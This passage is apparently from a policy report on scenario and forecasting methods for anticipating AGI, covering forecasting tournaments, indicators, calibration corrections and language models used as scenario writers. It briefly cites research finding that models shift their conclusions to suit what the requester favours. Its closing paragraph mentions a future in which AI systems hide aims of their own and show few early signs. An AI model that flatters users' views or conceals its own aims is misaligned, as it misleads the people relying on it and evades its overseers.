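Mellers and colleagues add that the training included decision trees and a warning against predicting too much change. Anyone who had built a cone of plausibility would recognise the advice about assumptions, causes, and best and worst cases, and Chang and colleagues wrote that they had modelled the training on what intelligence analysts already receive. The advice about totals and about change consists of rules for handling probabilities, aimed at the mistakes Tetlock's experts had made after imagining too many futures.

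That may be why the tournament's training helped when Tetlock's earlier exercises had done harm. The volunteers may have been able to think of more possibilities without letting each new one raise the total probability. The tournament's results cannot confirm this, because no group learned the scenario methods without the probability rules. The project also stopped testing scenario training separately after the first year. Chang and colleagues wrote that it merged the two kinds of training in the second year, while Mellers and colleagues listed only probability training for that year. The later versions of the training improved scores by 6 to 12 per cent.

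Some of the improvement may have come from extra effort. In the first year, volunteers trained in probability made more forecasts per question than untrained volunteers (1.58 against 1.35), and people who updated more often were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a benefit from both kinds of training.

In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained volunteers to tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, meaning how often similar things had happened before, were clearly more accurate than the others. Forecasts that relied on wildcards and accidents were not reliably more or less accurate. This is weak evidence about what caused the accuracy, because people chose when to tick each box and may have thought of wildcards mainly on hard questions. The results are still hard to transfer to AGI, because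 the principle with the most support requires past cases and AGI has none.

The tournament also shows that an average Brier score gives little information about rare events. One question, which opened in September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly how often such confrontations had happened before, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer, and the researchers counted this as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Steady forecasts of 15 and 19 per cent would have earned roughly those scores.

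The trained teams had not necessarily made a mistake, since events with a 15 per cent chance do happen. But high-impact/low-probability analysis is meant for similarly unlikely events with far larger consequences. Over the 85 questions of the first year, the difference between 1.44 and 1.31 changes the average score by less than 0.002. A technique could therefore make analysts much better or much worse at anticipating rare disasters and hardly affect their overall score.

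The volunteers also never had to write a scenario. They learned some advice and then forecast however they liked, so their accuracy is evidence about the advice, not about spending a day building a cone or a matrix. Researchers who studied full written scenarios mostly graded the text, and when Tetlock had experts work through detailed futures, their probabilities got worse. To test whether writing scenarios helps, the tournament would have needed two more groups in its first year. Both would have written full sets of scenarios before forecasting, but only one would have learned the probability rules.

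## Do the techniques only formalise what analysts already assume?

The complaint that a futures exercise only gives its authors' assumptions a formal shape can mean three quite different things:

- The product depends on what the analysts put in.
- The procedure makes people surer without giving them any new information.
- The procedure steers a group towards futures close to what it already believes.

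Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

### What would support each complaint

The product depends on the inputs, as it does with any method, even perfect reasoning. Suppose one analyst gives AGI by 2030 a 70 per cent chance and another gives it 10 per cent. Both then see an indicator that is three times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. The first analyst should move to 87.5 per cent and the second to 25. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 60 points to 62.5. After five independent indicators of the same strength, they would be at 99.8 and 96.4 per cent. Enough good evidence does bring analysts' estimates together, provided they agree on how much each piece counts.

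*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by Robert Aumann that rational people with identical priors must end up with the same probability if their probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. People who start with different priors have no such guarantee, so two teams that still disagree after building a cone of plausibility have not necessarily used it badly. It is more useful to measure how far a conclusion moves when the team changes one input at a time, because the largest swing shows which assumption needs the most work.

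Researchers could test whether a procedure adds only confidence by asking people for their probabilities and their confidence before and after the exercise, giving them no new facts, and comparing them with others who spent the same time thinking without a technique. If confidence rises and accuracy doesn't, the complaint is right. Group work complicates the test because members share information with each other. To test the effect on readers, researchers could give half of them a forecast as a paragraph and half the same forecast as a matrix with four named futures, then compare how far each half trusted it. The existing results are mixed. Tetlock's experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, probably because of the unpacking effect, but participants in Goodwin and colleagues' product-demand experiment became less overconfident when they had scenarios to read.

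The complaint that analysts steer the techniques towards what they already believe could be tested with two groups that hold different beliefs. Both would run the same procedure on the same material, and an outside panel would judge how far each future lay from each group's initial beliefs. If the two sets of futures were much alike, the complaint would fail. Derbyshire and colleagues found a small difference between "plausible" and "probable" values, which gives the complaint some indirect support, since a group that keeps only plausible futures may be keeping the ones it already expected.

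### Where the beliefs get in

The definition of AGI can introduce an assumption before analysts have named any drivers. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares two predictions. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person would cost. In a survey from April and May 2026, the panel's median date was 2050. Some of that 23-year gap may come from different meanings of "AGI". A team that adopts LEAP's definition has already pushed its expected date for AGI later. In its 2025 study, RAND took transformative AGI as given, which removed the question of whether AGI would matter.

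Analysts next choose the drivers and can leave some out, as the minister's team did with control of AI systems. In the cone of plausibility, the baseline then determines what counts as a departure.

The plausibility filter is harder for a reader to check, because the finished product doesn't show which combinations were deleted. A strong belief can also survive careful analysis. *Making Sense of Transnational Threats* (Fishbein and Treverton, 2004) gives the example of French intelligence, probably the best in the world at the time, whose studies of German tactics in early 1940 all supported the view that the main attack would come across the Belgian plains. The French general staff were confident in that view and gave too little weight to aerial photographs of German pontoon bridges near the Ardennes forest, where the main attack came.

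Choosing experts also means choosing their priors. The National Intelligence University study averaged ratings that specialists gave in 2022, so its futures reflect what those specialists expected that year, and a different panel might have expected something else. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

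An intelligence manager would naturally have picked the superforecasters, and the resulting baseline would have underestimated the pace of progress. Switching to company leaders because their forecasts came closest would also be risky, since they profit when people expect fast progress and 18 months is a short record.

The label "low probability" is the clearest example, because somebody has to decide that the event is unlikely before the analysis begins. Fishbein and Treverton describe the outcomes that such work covers as "almost by definition improbable". But in November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. An agency that published a low-probability paper on AGI by 2030 would contradict those experts through the label alone.

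### Two teams and one cone

Suppose two teams in different ministries are asked in January 2027 how the government should prepare for AGI over the years to 2035. They agree on a definition of AGI, read the same evidence and choose the same three drivers. Although both follow the British procedure exactly, one gives AGI by 2030 a 70 per cent chance and makes it the baseline, while the other gives it 10 per cent and makes it the wildcard.

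| | Early team | Late team |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumption about research** | AI systems direct most AI research by 2028 | People direct it until at least 2035 |
| **Assumption about chips** | Supply keeps growing at its present rate | Supply keeps growing at its present rate |
| **Assumption about governments** | They treat leading AI companies as strategic assets | They regulate them like other large firms |
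| **Baseline** | AGI in 2029, under close state supervision | No AGI by 2035; AI spreads as an ordinary tool |
| **If chip supply stalls** | AGI in 2030, but one company has most of the chips needed to run it | AI spreads slowly and mostly in rich countries |
| **If governments act differently** | AGI in 2029, in private hands | No AGI by 2035; rival blocs stop trading AI |
| **Wildcard** | A war halts chip production, and there is no AGI by 2035 | A chance discovery brings AGI in 2029 |
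| **Main indicators** | The leading company's advantage over the next; state control of chips | Adoption by firms; wages; trade restrictions |
| **Advice** | Secure the models and open talks with rivals now | Retrain workers, and look at the wildcard again next year |

AGI arrives by 2030 in three of the early team's four futures and in only one of the late team's. This difference follows directly from the teams' priors and is not a fault of the cone of plausibility.

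The wildcards are a worse problem. A wildcard has to overturn the baseline, so each team chose something dramatic. In the late team's futures, AGI arrives only through a chance discovery, never through the steady improvement of existing systems that the early team expects. If AI keeps getting better through 2027 and 2028, none of the late team's main indicators need change much, and the team may notice nothing wrong until AGI is close. Similarly, the early team's only future without AGI begins with a war, so the team isn't watching for an undramatic slowdown in which experiments stop producing improvements and investors lose patience.

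Both teams could have avoided this. They varied their assumptions about chips and governments but not the one about who directs research, presumably because each felt surest of it. If the late team had changed that assumption first, it would have had to write a future in which AGI arrives without a miracle. A sensible addition to the procedure would be to start with the assumption that would most damage the analysis if it were wrong, however sure of it the team feels.

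An invented example can show how a cone of plausibility might lead people back to what they already believe, but not how often this happens. Analysts working on real AGI questions might vary the awkward assumption without being told to.

### What a written assumption is good for

The minister can see from the two teams' ranges of futures that they agree about chips and disagree about who will direct AI research in 2028, which people can investigate. An average of their probabilities alone would have hidden this disagreement. It would have been 40 per cent, a figure that neither team believes, and two teams that both thought 40 per cent would have produced the same average.

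Something similar has happened between real teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-writers on the "AI 2027" scenario expect AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automates AI research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic" and traces it to the expectation that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains from the other side why a middle ground is hard to find. The two groups still wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together for Asterisk.

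They stated their assumptions in essays and debates, not with a cone or a matrix. This helped because opponents could challenge those assumptions, and an analyst can make assumptions open to challenge in ordinary prose. A structured technique helps mainly if it makes analysts state assumptions they would otherwise have left out.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) supports the idea that this is the right place to look. It maps the arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they differ mainly in their causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than in their morals. An analyst can write all of those down. But the paper also warns that the reasoning people express may not be the reasoning that produced their opinion. Likewise, the assumptions an analyst lists may not be the ones that produced the conclusion. If a colleague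 refutes one and the analyst's conclusion doesn't change, the conclusion probably never depended on it.

Somebody also has to review the listed assumptions later, or analysts get no feedback on them. Gustafson points to the UK Cabinet Office, which formally reviews intelligence products, and argues that a record reviewers can follow lets them give analysts the feedback they need to improve.

### Fishbein and Treverton on occasional use

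Warren Fishbein of the CIA and Gregory Treverton of RAND thought the agencies were failing at this. In 2003 their organisations held workshops on how what-if analysis, scenarios and similar techniques, which they called alternative analysis, could help with terrorism, weapons proliferation and other threats that cross borders. In *Rethinking “Alternative Analysis” to Address Transnational Threats*, Fishbein and Treverton (2004) concluded that alternative analysis had not been particularly effective. Analysts used it sporadically, and usually as a "nice to have" addition to a conventional analysis.

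They gave several reasons why a single exercise has so little effect. People more easily remember information that fits their expectations, so an unwelcome alternative fades from memory after the workshop. Analysts change jobs, and their successors never took part. Analysts also use a technique to answer one specific question, such as what would happen if a certain country acquired a nuclear weapon, but a terrorist network can change its methods before they finish the paper.

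Their best example is Pearl Harbor, which Schelling's point about unstudied contingencies does not fully explain, because studying the possibility of such an attack was evidently not enough. In early 1941, senior US Navy officers wrote a secret report on the possibility of a torpedo attack by carrier-launched aircraft. Senior officials read it with interest and then set it aside.

Fishbein and Treverton wanted continuous questioning instead. They took the idea from Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who had studied aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, where conditions shift constantly and accidents are rare. People who work there treat even a small failure as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system, and distrust quiet periods. For analysts, the proposals included:

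- *Pre-mortems.* A group imagines that it has failed to warn of something and works out how that happened. Fishbein and Treverton thought this did the job of a high-impact/low-probability exercise while being informal enough to repeat often.
- *Reviews out loud.* Surgical teams at a New England hospital go through the possible causes aloud when a patient under anaesthetic has trouble breathing, which sharply reduced their errors. Analysts could do the same with any report that doesn't fit.
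- *Stored alternatives.* Software keeps old hypotheses and brings them up when a related report arrives.
- *Mixed biases.* Managers deliberately put people with different habits of mind on one team, as some Wall Street firms pair young staff with colleagues over 50.

The argument suits AGI in one respect, because facts about AI go out of date quickly. In March 2025 Todd published figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. AI progressed faster than those figures projected, even though the article argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A cone built that spring and never revised would have had the same fault.

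In other respects the comparison with carriers is weaker. A deck crew knows within seconds whether a landing has gone wrong, and can learn from thousands of landings. Analysts of AGI may wait years to find out whether a judgement was right, so they could question themselves every week without getting any better at judging. Constant questioning also takes time, and Fishbein and Treverton had already listed lost coverage of current events among the drawbacks of occasional exercises. They also wrote that nobody could say confidently that their approach would improve warning.

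The proposal to mix biases within each team may matter more than the proposal to keep questioning. If everyone on the late team thinks AGI is decades away, they could hold a discussion every week without anyone challenging that view.

### The missing experiment

To test this directly, researchers would recruit analysts with firmly opposed views about AI and give them all the same evidence. They would randomly assign some to build a cone of plausibility and others to spend the same time thinking however they liked. Some groups would be like-minded and others mixed. Before and after the exercise, each analyst would privately give probabilities for questions due to be resolved within a year or two. The researchers would also record every future that a group proposed and then dropped, to show what the plausibility filter excluded.

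They would have to measure accuracy as well as convergence, since people can converge on a wrong answer. Even a gain in accuracy could mislead them. Take the analysts who gave AGI by 2030 a 70 per cent and a 10 per cent chance, and suppose they simply split the difference and both say 40. On the Brier score, where lower is better:

| | Average score at 70 and 10 | Average score at 40 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
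| AGI arrives by 2030 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| AGI does not arrive by 2030 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The average improves by 0.18 whatever happens, although neither analyst has learned anything about AI. To show that a technique adds something, the researchers would have to compare its results with a plain average of people's initial answers.

Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) ran part of this experiment in *The CACHE Study*. They gave 27 people, mostly students, the case of a 1989 explosion that killed 47 crewmen on the battleship USS Iowa. Investigators had proposed three causes: friction, a crew member ramming the powder too hard, and suicide. The researchers planted a belief in one cause by giving each participant the role of an expert from the agency that favoured it and showing them evidence for it first. By the end, everyone had seen the same 80 items of evidence, which the researchers had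 balanced so that an unbiased person would judge the three causes about equally likely.

Everyone used ACH in shared software. Nine people worked alone, nine in three like-minded groups, and nine in three groups whose members each favoured a different cause.

| | Belief in the planted cause after the first batch of evidence | Belief at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 57% | 72% |
| Mixed groups | 56% | 47% |
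| People working alone | 62% | 41% |

The like-minded groups became more confident as evidence against their view accumulated. They had the same matrix as everyone else, so the matrix did not prevent this. The result supports Fishbein and Treverton on mixing people with different biases, although people working alone did about as well as the mixed groups. A manager might conclude that analysts do better alone than in a like-minded team.

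Participants in the study also selected evidence to suit their beliefs. They put 79 per cent of the evidence supporting their planted cause into their matrices, compared with 64 per cent of the evidence supporting the other causes. They included 64 per cent of the evidence against their planted cause and 78 per cent of the evidence against the others. The software allowed them to leave items out, just as a cone allows a team to leave out a future.

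The study had no group without ACH, and participants had held their beliefs for only a few minutes, whereas a specialist may have held a view of AGI for a decade. Three groups of each kind is a very small sample, and the participants were explaining a past event. Convertino and colleagues do describe a 1989 experiment closer to futures work, in which pairs of intelligence analysts considered how a scenario might unfold as new evidence came in. What the analysts learned first still had too much influence on their final judgements.

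Other researchers have tried to bring opposed priors about AI closer together without using any of the official techniques. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In one from 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics exchanged arguments for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. *Why They Disagree* likewise notes that months of structured exchange between opposing experts have produced little convergence.

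Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more change in their beliefs than that. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. But these changes are self-reported, and the scholars could often run a new study to test their disagreement. The two sides in the AI project had to argue mostly about future events, and most of their short-term questions will not have answers until 2030.

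## How can scenarios about AGI be checked against events?

The two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument. Events might change their views more, provided each side has written down beforehand what it expects to happen and by when. People who write scenarios seldom do this, and a scenario with no dates and no observable steps is consistent with almost anything that happens.

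### Attaching questions to scenarios

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes the best-known remedy, which is to use scenarios for the long term and attach a cluster of short-term questions to each. Forecasters give probabilities for the questions and keep revising them. As the answers come in, analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions. Scoblic and Tetlock combined the two methods because they thought scenarios and forecasts fail in opposite ways. A set of scenarios can cover so much that a policymaker doesn't know which one to prepare for, while a forecast gives the probability of one narrow event but not how much it would matter.

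Each question used to check a scenario has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. The questions also have to be short-term, because even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away.

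Scoblic and Tetlock tried this on four futures that RAND had written for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to collapse. Their questions for the triumphant future included whether China would control Itu Aba, a disputed island that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023.

Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since at least the early 1960s, when US analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet bloc. The main advantage claimed for forecasting questions over such lists is that a forecast can change before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise the chance of China taking an island held by Taiwan from 10 to 20 per cent, the US Navy has a warning while Taiwan still holds the island.

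Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried the idea on technology policy in a pilot project called Foretell. According to CSET's *Future Indices*, Foretell gathered probabilities from a crowd on specific near-term questions to make broad scenarios easier to analyse quantitatively. Analysts can use such a pilot to check how well a crowd answers near-term questions, but they can't tell whether the answers pointed to the right scenario until the scenario's date arrives.

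The minister's team would have to rewrite its watch list to use this method. One of its signs was that AI systems choose experiments as well as senior researchers do in a blind comparison. A clairvoyant could not say whether this had happened without knowing which systems, researchers and judges the team meant. The team might do better to ask, "Before 1 July 2028, will METR publish a central estimate that progress at any AI company is at least four times as fast as in 2024?" METR has already published an estimate of this kind, so the team would know where to look for the answer. The question still needs a rule for what happens if no company gives METR access, because a "no" for that reason would not be evidence about the pace of research.

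### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator has to be much more likely under one future than under another. The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much the analyst should revise her estimate if the indicator appears, but not how much she can expect to learn by watching for it. Each of the two indicators below is four times as likely to appear if AI rapidly automates AI research as if it doesn't. The analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability of rapid automation.

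| | Chance of appearing if automation is rapid | Chance if it is not | Her probability if it appears | Her probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common indicator | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Rare indicator | 8% | 2% | 50% | 19% |

The analyst will see the common indicator about a third of the time, and its absence is also good evidence. The rare one will probably never appear, and she will learn almost nothing from its absence. The question about Chinese growth relied on a rare indicator. Growth of 10 per cent was improbable even if China was on its way to triumph, so the actual figure of about 5 per cent did little to distinguish the four futures. A threshold closer to what people expected would have been more informative.

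The indicator also has to be observable in time to act on. Much of the best evidence about automated research is internal to companies, and Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. An outside sign with a likelihood ratio of two may be more useful to a government than an inside sign with a ratio of ten that it learns of a year later.

Analysts should set their indicators in advance because people are poor at recognising important events as they happen. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a statistical study of nearly two million US State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events would matter later. Once the outcome is known, the signs look obvious, and Gustafson recommends explicit indicators partly to protect against this hindsight bias. The team should write down the two probabilities as well as the event. Otherwise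 an analyst who dislikes the result can later dismiss the event as weak evidence.

### How far two indicators should move an analyst

Suppose the common indicator appears, followed by a second, independent one of equal strength. Each multiplies an analyst's odds by four. The first analyst began at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and moves to even odds and then 4 to 1. A more sceptical colleague began at 5 per cent, or 1 to 19, and moves to 4 to 19 and then 16 to 19.

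| Indicators seen | Analyst who starts at 20% | Analyst who starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 17% |
| Two | 80% | 46% |
| Three | 94% | 77% |

After two indicators, one analyst thinks rapid automation is likely and the other still thinks it slightly less likely than not. Neither has made a mistake; they disagree because their starting odds differ by a factor of 4.75. The sceptic therefore always needs a little more than one extra indicator to reach the other's current odds. Measuring their disagreement about priors in indicators lets the minister ask how long it will take to settle. If suitable indicators turn up about twice a year, the sceptic will be roughly six or seven months behind. That delay is tolerable if a precaution takes a month to arrange, but much less so if it takes two years.

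The table assumes that the analysts agree on the ratio. For AGI they have no past cases to calculate it from, so the ratio is a judgement too. A sceptic who thinks the first indicator is only one and a half times as likely under rapid automation as otherwise will move from 5 per cent to 7. It would help to ask people on both sides for their ratios first, then watch the indicators they roughly agree on.

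Dependence between indicators causes larger errors. Many signs of progress in AI have a common cause. When a company finishes a better model, its score on a coding test, its sales to programmers and its time horizon can all rise together. Suppose the second indicator, taken alone, is still four times as likely under rapid automation. Once the first has appeared, however, the second has a 90 per cent chance of following if automation is rapid and 60 per cent if it isn't, so its ratio falls to 1.5. The first analyst should go from 50 per cent to 60, and the sceptic from 17 to 24. If they multiply by four again, they will report 80 and 46. The people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) who counted two inseparable clues as two pieces of evidence made the same mistake.

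A cluster of questions therefore needs variety to be useful. Scoblic and Tetlock compare a varied cluster to a portfolio of shares that don't rise and fall together. For a scenario of rapid automation, a team might combine measures of research speed, hiring, and how companies divide their chips between customers and research, though even these would share some causes.

The same arithmetic can be used to update on a change in a forecast. Before either indicator appears, the first analyst expects to see the common one with a probability of 32 per cent. If a crowd of good forecasters now puts it at 50 per cent, she can average her two possible conclusions, 50 per cent if it appears and 6 per cent if it doesn't, and move from 20 to 28 per cent months before she knows whether it will appear. This works only if the indicator would still be equally good evidence given the forecasters' reasons. If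 they raised their estimate because a company had promised to publish something whatever its results, she should stay at 20 per cent.

### Correcting forecasts from a record

Agencies could also correct their analysts' probabilities after the fact if they kept a record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a unit that kept one. Its 15 analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government, and between 2005 and 2011 they gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal drafts. Of 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes, 94 per cent were on the right side of 50 per cent. However, the analysts were underconfident, as events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and those they called unlikely happened less often.

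Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme with a formula in which f is the analyst's probability and t is the corrected one:

t = f^2.2 ÷ (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

The adjustment raises a forecast of 75 per cent to 92 and leaves 50 unchanged. It reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The unit used only nine points on its scale, and moving each adjusted forecast to the nearest of those gave a gap of 4.6 points. The exponent was chosen to fit these same forecasts, so it would probably do somewhat less well on new ones.

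In a later Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), researchers translated words such as "likely" into numbers in 2,013 forecasts and found the forecasts well calibrated but again underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and calculated that accuracy drops substantially when readers rely on their own understanding of such words, which may differ from the researchers'. They recommend stating the numbers in the forecasts.

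Training is a less reliable correction. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Beforehand, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges for city populations and underconfident when judging which of two cities was larger. Afterwards, their ranges were better, but they were even more underconfident on the second task. The course seems to have made them less confident in general, which helps only where they had been overconfident. Chang and colleagues had warned about this overcorrection.

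None of this transfers easily to AGI. The correction describes a set of forecasts, while "AGI by 2030" is a single forecast that will come true or fail once. If the early and late teams from the two ministries applied the Canadian formula, the early team's 70 per cent would become 87 and the late team's 10 per cent would become 1, so the teams would be further apart but no better informed. The rounded version is worse because it turns 10 per cent into zero, which treats as impossible the kind of event that high-impact/low-probability analysis exists to examine. An analyst who starts at zero also stays there whatever evidence she sees, because updating multiplies the starting probability.

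Recalibrating the probabilities of a set of scenarios also raises a mathematical problem. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) proved that if someone's probabilities obey the laws of probability, no rule that depends only on the number can change them without breaking those laws. For example, if four futures, of which exactly one will happen, are each given 25 per cent, the rounded Canadian rule turns every 25 into 10, and the total falls from 100 to 40 per cent. The rule works for single yes-or-no questions because it treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. For a matrix of futures, a manager would have to rescale the results to total 100 per cent, which in this example returns every future to 25.

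A manager could pool an analyst's forecast of AGI with her forecasts about model releases and test scores, which can be checked within months, and apply the same correction to all of them. This assumes that she errs in the same way on AGI as on the short-term questions. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* gives a reason to doubt that. It says analysts do well when they extrapolate from the present, but even seasoned ones are "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm or something wholly new. Mandel and Barnes advised other intelligence organisations not to copy their correction without studying their own forecasts first. Kadane and Fischhoff prefer to improve the original judgements by giving forecasters prompt, unambiguous feedback. Short-term questions about AI could provide that feedback, even if nobody corrects the long-term estimate.

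### Language models as scenario writers

Many organisations have already handed part of the work to AI. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in mid-2025, in which 63 per cent used AI to develop scenarios. Researchers have mostly judged the results by what readers thought of them:

- Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared a traditional workshop with an AI-assisted one, using 32 managers from three Taiwanese firms, and relied on how the managers perceived the process.
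- *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) had a small language model write scenarios. A human evaluator and several other models all gave them more than 70 per cent on every measure, but the study also warned of cultural biases that fit the region badly.
- *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) had language models stand in for a panel of experts on the future of generative AI. The simulated panel produced varied perspectives and never got tired. It also had built-in biases, and its answers depended on the starting conditions.

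*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested structured techniques directly in a much larger experiment. It gave 15 language models 988 cases, such as accident investigations and company accounts, with the conclusions removed, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model worked once without help and once with a library of 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook, including ACH and structured brainstorming. Another model then compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings closely matched those of human experts.

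The techniques helped some models and harmed others. The changes ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60, on a rating scale where about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Across all 15 models, there was almost no relation between a model's strength and the effect, although the weakest model gained the most and one of the strongest lost the most. One cause of failure was that a model dropped candidate hypotheses as it worked through the steps, so a technique meant to widen the range of explanations narrowed it. A plausibility filter can have the same effect in a human workshop. The cases involved explaining past events, and companies have since released stronger models, so an agency would need to test the model it planned to use.

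Models also seem weakest at separating facts from assumptions, a step the futures techniques depend on. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study that graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the US government's analytic standards. They scored best on tasks such as presenting alternatives and arguing clearly, but struggled to express uncertainty and to separate facts from assumptions and judgements. Readers can more easily challenge a set of four futures that lists its assumptions, even if it is clumsily written, than a fluent set that leaves them buried in the prose.

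A model may also agree with whatever an analyst already believes. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when the request favored a particular answer. The early team and the late team could therefore give the same model the same evidence and each get support for its own view. Models may not add much variety across many users. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, conclude that models can't replace the differences between people. The risk of too little variety seems particularly high for AGI, because a model will have been trained on the same few influential scenarios that RAND and CIGI drew on. A simple check would be to have several models and several people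 write futures separately, remove the names, and count how many distinct drivers each group used.

Hardly anyone has compared machine-made scenarios with later events. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) did so in *Polyscene*, using a planning program that searches through permitted sequences of events and uses no language model. They described six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowed up to five events, and collected every distinct pattern of wars that the program could reach. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one pattern. These included all three pairs between which war actually broke out over the next five years.

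Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about one time in 45, but an informed person in 2021 would not have picked at random, so a list of the five most hostile pairs would be a fairer comparison. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published after the wars, so hindsight could have influenced which countries and events they put into the program, even though its starting data were from 2021. Their second test was easier to pass. For the Suez Canal, the program produced three outcomes: the route closes, ships divert, or both. These covered the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions around the Red Sea from December 2023. None included the production halts of January 2024, which would have mattered most to a manufacturer.

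### What checking costs

A full scenario project takes three or four months according to RANE's *scenario planning and strategic forecasting* (2015), and often 12 to 18 months according to QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty*. *Outsmarting uncertainty* also reports that a government pilot with language models cut costs by 60 per cent. Few agencies will repeat such a project every time a new AI model comes out. Keeping a set of questions up to date takes much less time. If five analysts spend ten minutes on each of 20 questions, each quarterly update takes about 17 hours of work. Writing good questions and settling their answers takes longer. In the Canadian unit, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

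Some analysts object to scoring altogether. MITRE collected their arguments, including that a warning issued early enough to be useful will often be less accurate than a late one, and that a forecast may be good even if it doesn't come true. If the minister reads a warning about the theft of a leading model, pays for better security, and no theft follows, simple scoring would treat the warning as an error. A team can partly avoid this by forecasting the chance of theft if security stays as it is, but nobody can score that forecast once security has changed. The Canadian unit's analysts and managers classified 15 per cent of their judgements as conditional, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of their study. The proportion is far higher in a set of AGI scenarios, since most of what RAND wrote in its eight futures applies only if AGI arrives.

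Analysts can score their short-term questions and still keep futures that no such question can test. The minister's team left out the future in which AI systems hide aims of their own, and such systems would by definition produce few early signs. Analysts might never be able to score a paper on that future, but writing it would have led the team to add control over AI systems to its list of drivers.
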